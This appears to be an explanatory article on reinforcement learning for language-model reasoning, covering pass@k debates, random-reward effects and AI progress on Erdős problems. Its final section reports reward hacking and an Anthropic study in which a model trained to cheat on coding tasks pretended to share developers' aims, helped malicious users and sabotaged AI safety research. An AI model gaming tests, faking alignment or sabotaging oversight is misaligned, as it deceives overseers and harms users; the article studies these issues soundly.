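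Yuan and colleagues think the pessimistic results come from testing on problems that the base model already solves fairly often given many attempts. Such problems leave little room for pass@k to rise.

Larger models can also solve longer chains of problems than those they trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the answer to one became an input to the next, then tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights got 69% of these right after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%.

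Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to reuse partial calculations in arrangements absent from training. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on expressions nested entirely on the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)).

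In *Select and Improve* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on chains of three to five modular arithmetic problems. The models could already solve the problems separately, but only those that had first received some supervised examples of two-part chains improved. Their gains were substantial, while the other models didn't improve at all. The researchers acknowledge that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues' model practised on pairs, which it could perhaps solve occasionally by chance, whereas a model that always fails on chains of three gets no reward to learn from.

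### Experiments that control the pretraining data

These disagreements are hard to resolve with commercial models because nobody outside the company knows what the pretraining text contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by pretraining small models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems, each requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then applied GRPO with problems of various lengths and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

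On problems of up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, it could raise pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points. Training worked best on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally. Much easier problems left little room for improvement, and the model solved much harder ones too rarely to learn from them. Zhang and colleagues call this range the model's "edge of competence", and argue that the two camps had been testing different parts of it.

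They also tested whether a skill would transfer to a new setting, such as from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning couldn't transfer the skill. At 1%, the skill transferred well, even when the data included only the simplest problems in that setting.

Abdulsalam and colleagues controlled pretraining in a similar way and could also see what kind of solution the model had found. Their model learned to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, one rule at a time. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" shortens to "bc" and then to "a". In the later task, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter using at most 256 tokens. On the hardest problems, applying one rule at a time would exceed this limit.

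The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combined several steps, such as going directly from "bae" to "a", and reused them across problems. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

The base model's failure in all 1,024 attempts exaggerates the difference between the models. The hardest problems followed the same rules as the easy ones, but solving them the long way took more tokens than the limit allowed. Reinforcement learning did add a shortcut, but the base model might have solved some of these problems without it if the limit had been higher.

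The researchers also trained a model to imitate its own successful attempts. It improved faster at first, then levelled off. A successful attempt can contain an invalid step that did no harm, and imitation teaches that step too. GRPO made invalid steps less likely because it compares successes with failures, and invalid steps were more common in the failures. Both methods used the same problems and check, so this is good evidence that the objective made a difference.

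But reinforcement learning never reliably found the shortcuts if the pretraining data rarely showed several shortening steps in a row, even when the total number of shortening steps was the same as in a successful run.

A test on a real language model gave similar results. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits one part at a time and then applied GRPO. At some levels, the step-by-step method no longer fitted within the token limit. For each of these levels, the table shows how many of 40 circuits the model solved within 16 attempts.

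| Steps required | Solved |
|---|---|
| Slightly too many | 27 |
| More | 20 |
| More still | 6 |
| Most | 4 |

The model rarely solved any of these before GRPO, even with 1,024 attempts. It also learned to shorten "X or (Y xor Y)" to "X", and applied this correctly in 7 of 9 circuits, though training had never shown or required it. ("Y xor Y" is always false, so it adds nothing.)

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea of an edge of competence to ordinary models. Its method uses pass@k to find the problems a model can barely solve, provides teacher guidance on those and harder ones, and then trains the model with reinforcement learning. Both pass@1 and pass@256 rose in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Some of the improvement must come from the teacher, since Yue and colleagues had already shown that learning from a stronger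 model can raise pass@k.

### Random rewards

In 2025, Shao and others reported that some models improved even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect checks, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 benchmark from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. The effect also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

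A random reward contains no information about which answers are right, so the improvement has to come from something the model already had, though researchers disagree about what that was.

Clipping is one possible explanation. Random rewards should raise and lower a token's probability equally on average, but clipping stops an update once the probability has changed by a fifth. A token that starts at 90% can't rise that far without passing 100%, so clipping only limits its decreases, at 72%. Training would therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model usually writes. Shao and others argued that in Qwen2.5-Math this was a habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.

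The model may also have memorised the test. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it correctly completed the rest of the wording for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a new benchmark that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that meaningless rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

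Part of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from models getting used to the prompt format rather than getting better at mathematics. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's base models were much less accurate when questions were put in the official chat format, so their scores before training probably understated what they could do.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes some of this, arguing that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how evenly the model spreads its probabilities. It also argues that contamination is unlikely to explain its results, because its training problems don't appear in the published list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is weaker evidence than the completion test, since the list may be incomplete and the concern is mostly about the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the experiments used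 different models, prompts and clipping.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the oddity to measure how much ability is dormant in a model. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model received random tokens in place of a maths question and random rewards for its answers. The results differed greatly depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. The paper suggests that the instruction can bring out useful behaviour by itself, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

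A higher score after RLVR is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. Researchers need to compare correct rewards with random ones, use models from several families, and test on problems written after each model's pretraining data cutoff.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved problems are the clearest test of whether a model can go beyond the answers in its training text. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which most mathematicians believed. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model and said that outside mathematicians had checked the proof. In August, the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on ten long-standing problems.

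A company can choose which successes to publish, so Epoch AI, a research organisation, set up a more controlled test. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, picked 68 conjectures that were unsolved in August 2026 and he considered difficult and important. Models had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300.

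According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra raised its total to five. These attempts and the official run together cost over $220,000.

One of the five was a question from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Mathematicians had found sets where the fraction was about 0.22. Astra proved that, for some large values of n, the fraction can be as small as one likes.

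In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom looked at whether repeated successes used the same argument. Astra disproved one conjecture six times, in what they provisionally count as three distinct ways. This variety would be odd if Astra were recalling a stored proof. They are cautious about how original the solutions are, because a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem, and mathematicians need time to judge originality.

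By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, counting solutions from anyone, with or without AI. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month.

These results refute the claim that such systems can't get past the answers people already know, since nobody had written down a solution for Astra to imitate. But the claim was about what prediction can teach, and Astra is much more than a pretrained predictor. It had been through post-training, and in the official run it worked on the two conjectures for 15 and 16 hours, with mathematical software, 476,000 research papers and a copy of Lean to test its proofs.

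After an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, the company's researchers credited both reinforcement learning and much longer thinking time in comments to Scientific American. One of them said the extra time had given "surprising gains". The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports criticism that the company revealed little about how it had built the model.

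To measure how much each training stage contributed, someone would have to give Astra's base model and copies from each later stage the same problems, tools and budget. Epoch tested only models that had finished most or all of their training. The small experiments make it plausible that pretraining supplied the techniques and reinforcement learning made them reliable enough to combine over thousands of steps, but the tasks in those experiments were thousands of times simpler.

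### Whether a rewarded model wants reward

In his 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target", the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that a model rewarded thousands of times for right answers will not necessarily come to want reward.

In a method like GRPO, reward affects only the size and direction of the change to the weights. The model doesn't receive reward as an input, and the weights change after the attempt is over. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If careful algebra produced the answer 204, training makes careful algebra more likely. A model comes to pursue reward only if thoughts about reward helped produce good answers. Turner compared reward to a chisel that shapes the model, and nothing in the process requires the model to care about reward. The argument about evolution and arithmetic involves the same gap between an objective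 and the mechanism it produces.

Some readers replied that the argument doesn't apply to every kind of reinforcement learning. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, chooses moves by predicting their rewards, so it does aim at predicted reward. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without such planning, a group that includes GRPO.

A more serious worry is that training may select for models that seek reward. Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that a capable model that understands how its developers score it could do well by working out what will score highly. Such a model would outscore an honest one wherever the check is flawed. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on deceptive AI also treated a reward-seeking model as one of several realistic outcomes of training. This is compatible with Turner's argument, which is only that training a model on reward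 does not automatically make it want reward.

The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the check is accurate. They can behave differently when a program can pass its tests without doing what the user wanted. Researchers call passing the tests this way reward hacking. But a model that does this may have learned a habit of satisfying tests without aiming for a high score. A more revealing test would be to tell a model that a task has an unusual scoring rule and see whether it changes its behaviour to suit the rule.

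Whether a model learns to cheat also depends on what it could do beforehand. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can't exploit a flaw unless it discovers how during training. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it to cheat, while Qwen models of similar size did not. Zhang and colleagues found that checking the steps as well as the answer reduced reward hacking in their word problems.

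In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in tests that had nothing to do with passing such tasks. They had given the pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from the company's own training that they knew could be cheated in those ways. In the other tests, the model pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage research on AI safety. Ordinary RLHF afterwards made it behave well in conversations, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

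This resembles the emergent misalignment that follows fine-tuning on insecure code, except that no one gave the model bad answers to imitate. Inoculation worked here too. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated but showed far less of the other misbehaviour.

That last result supports Turner's narrower claim, because the models turned out differently with and without the permission even though the reward and the cheating were the same. A simple desire for reward wouldn't explain the sabotage, since those tests didn't reward it. The study doesn't show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers had told the model about the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks worked.
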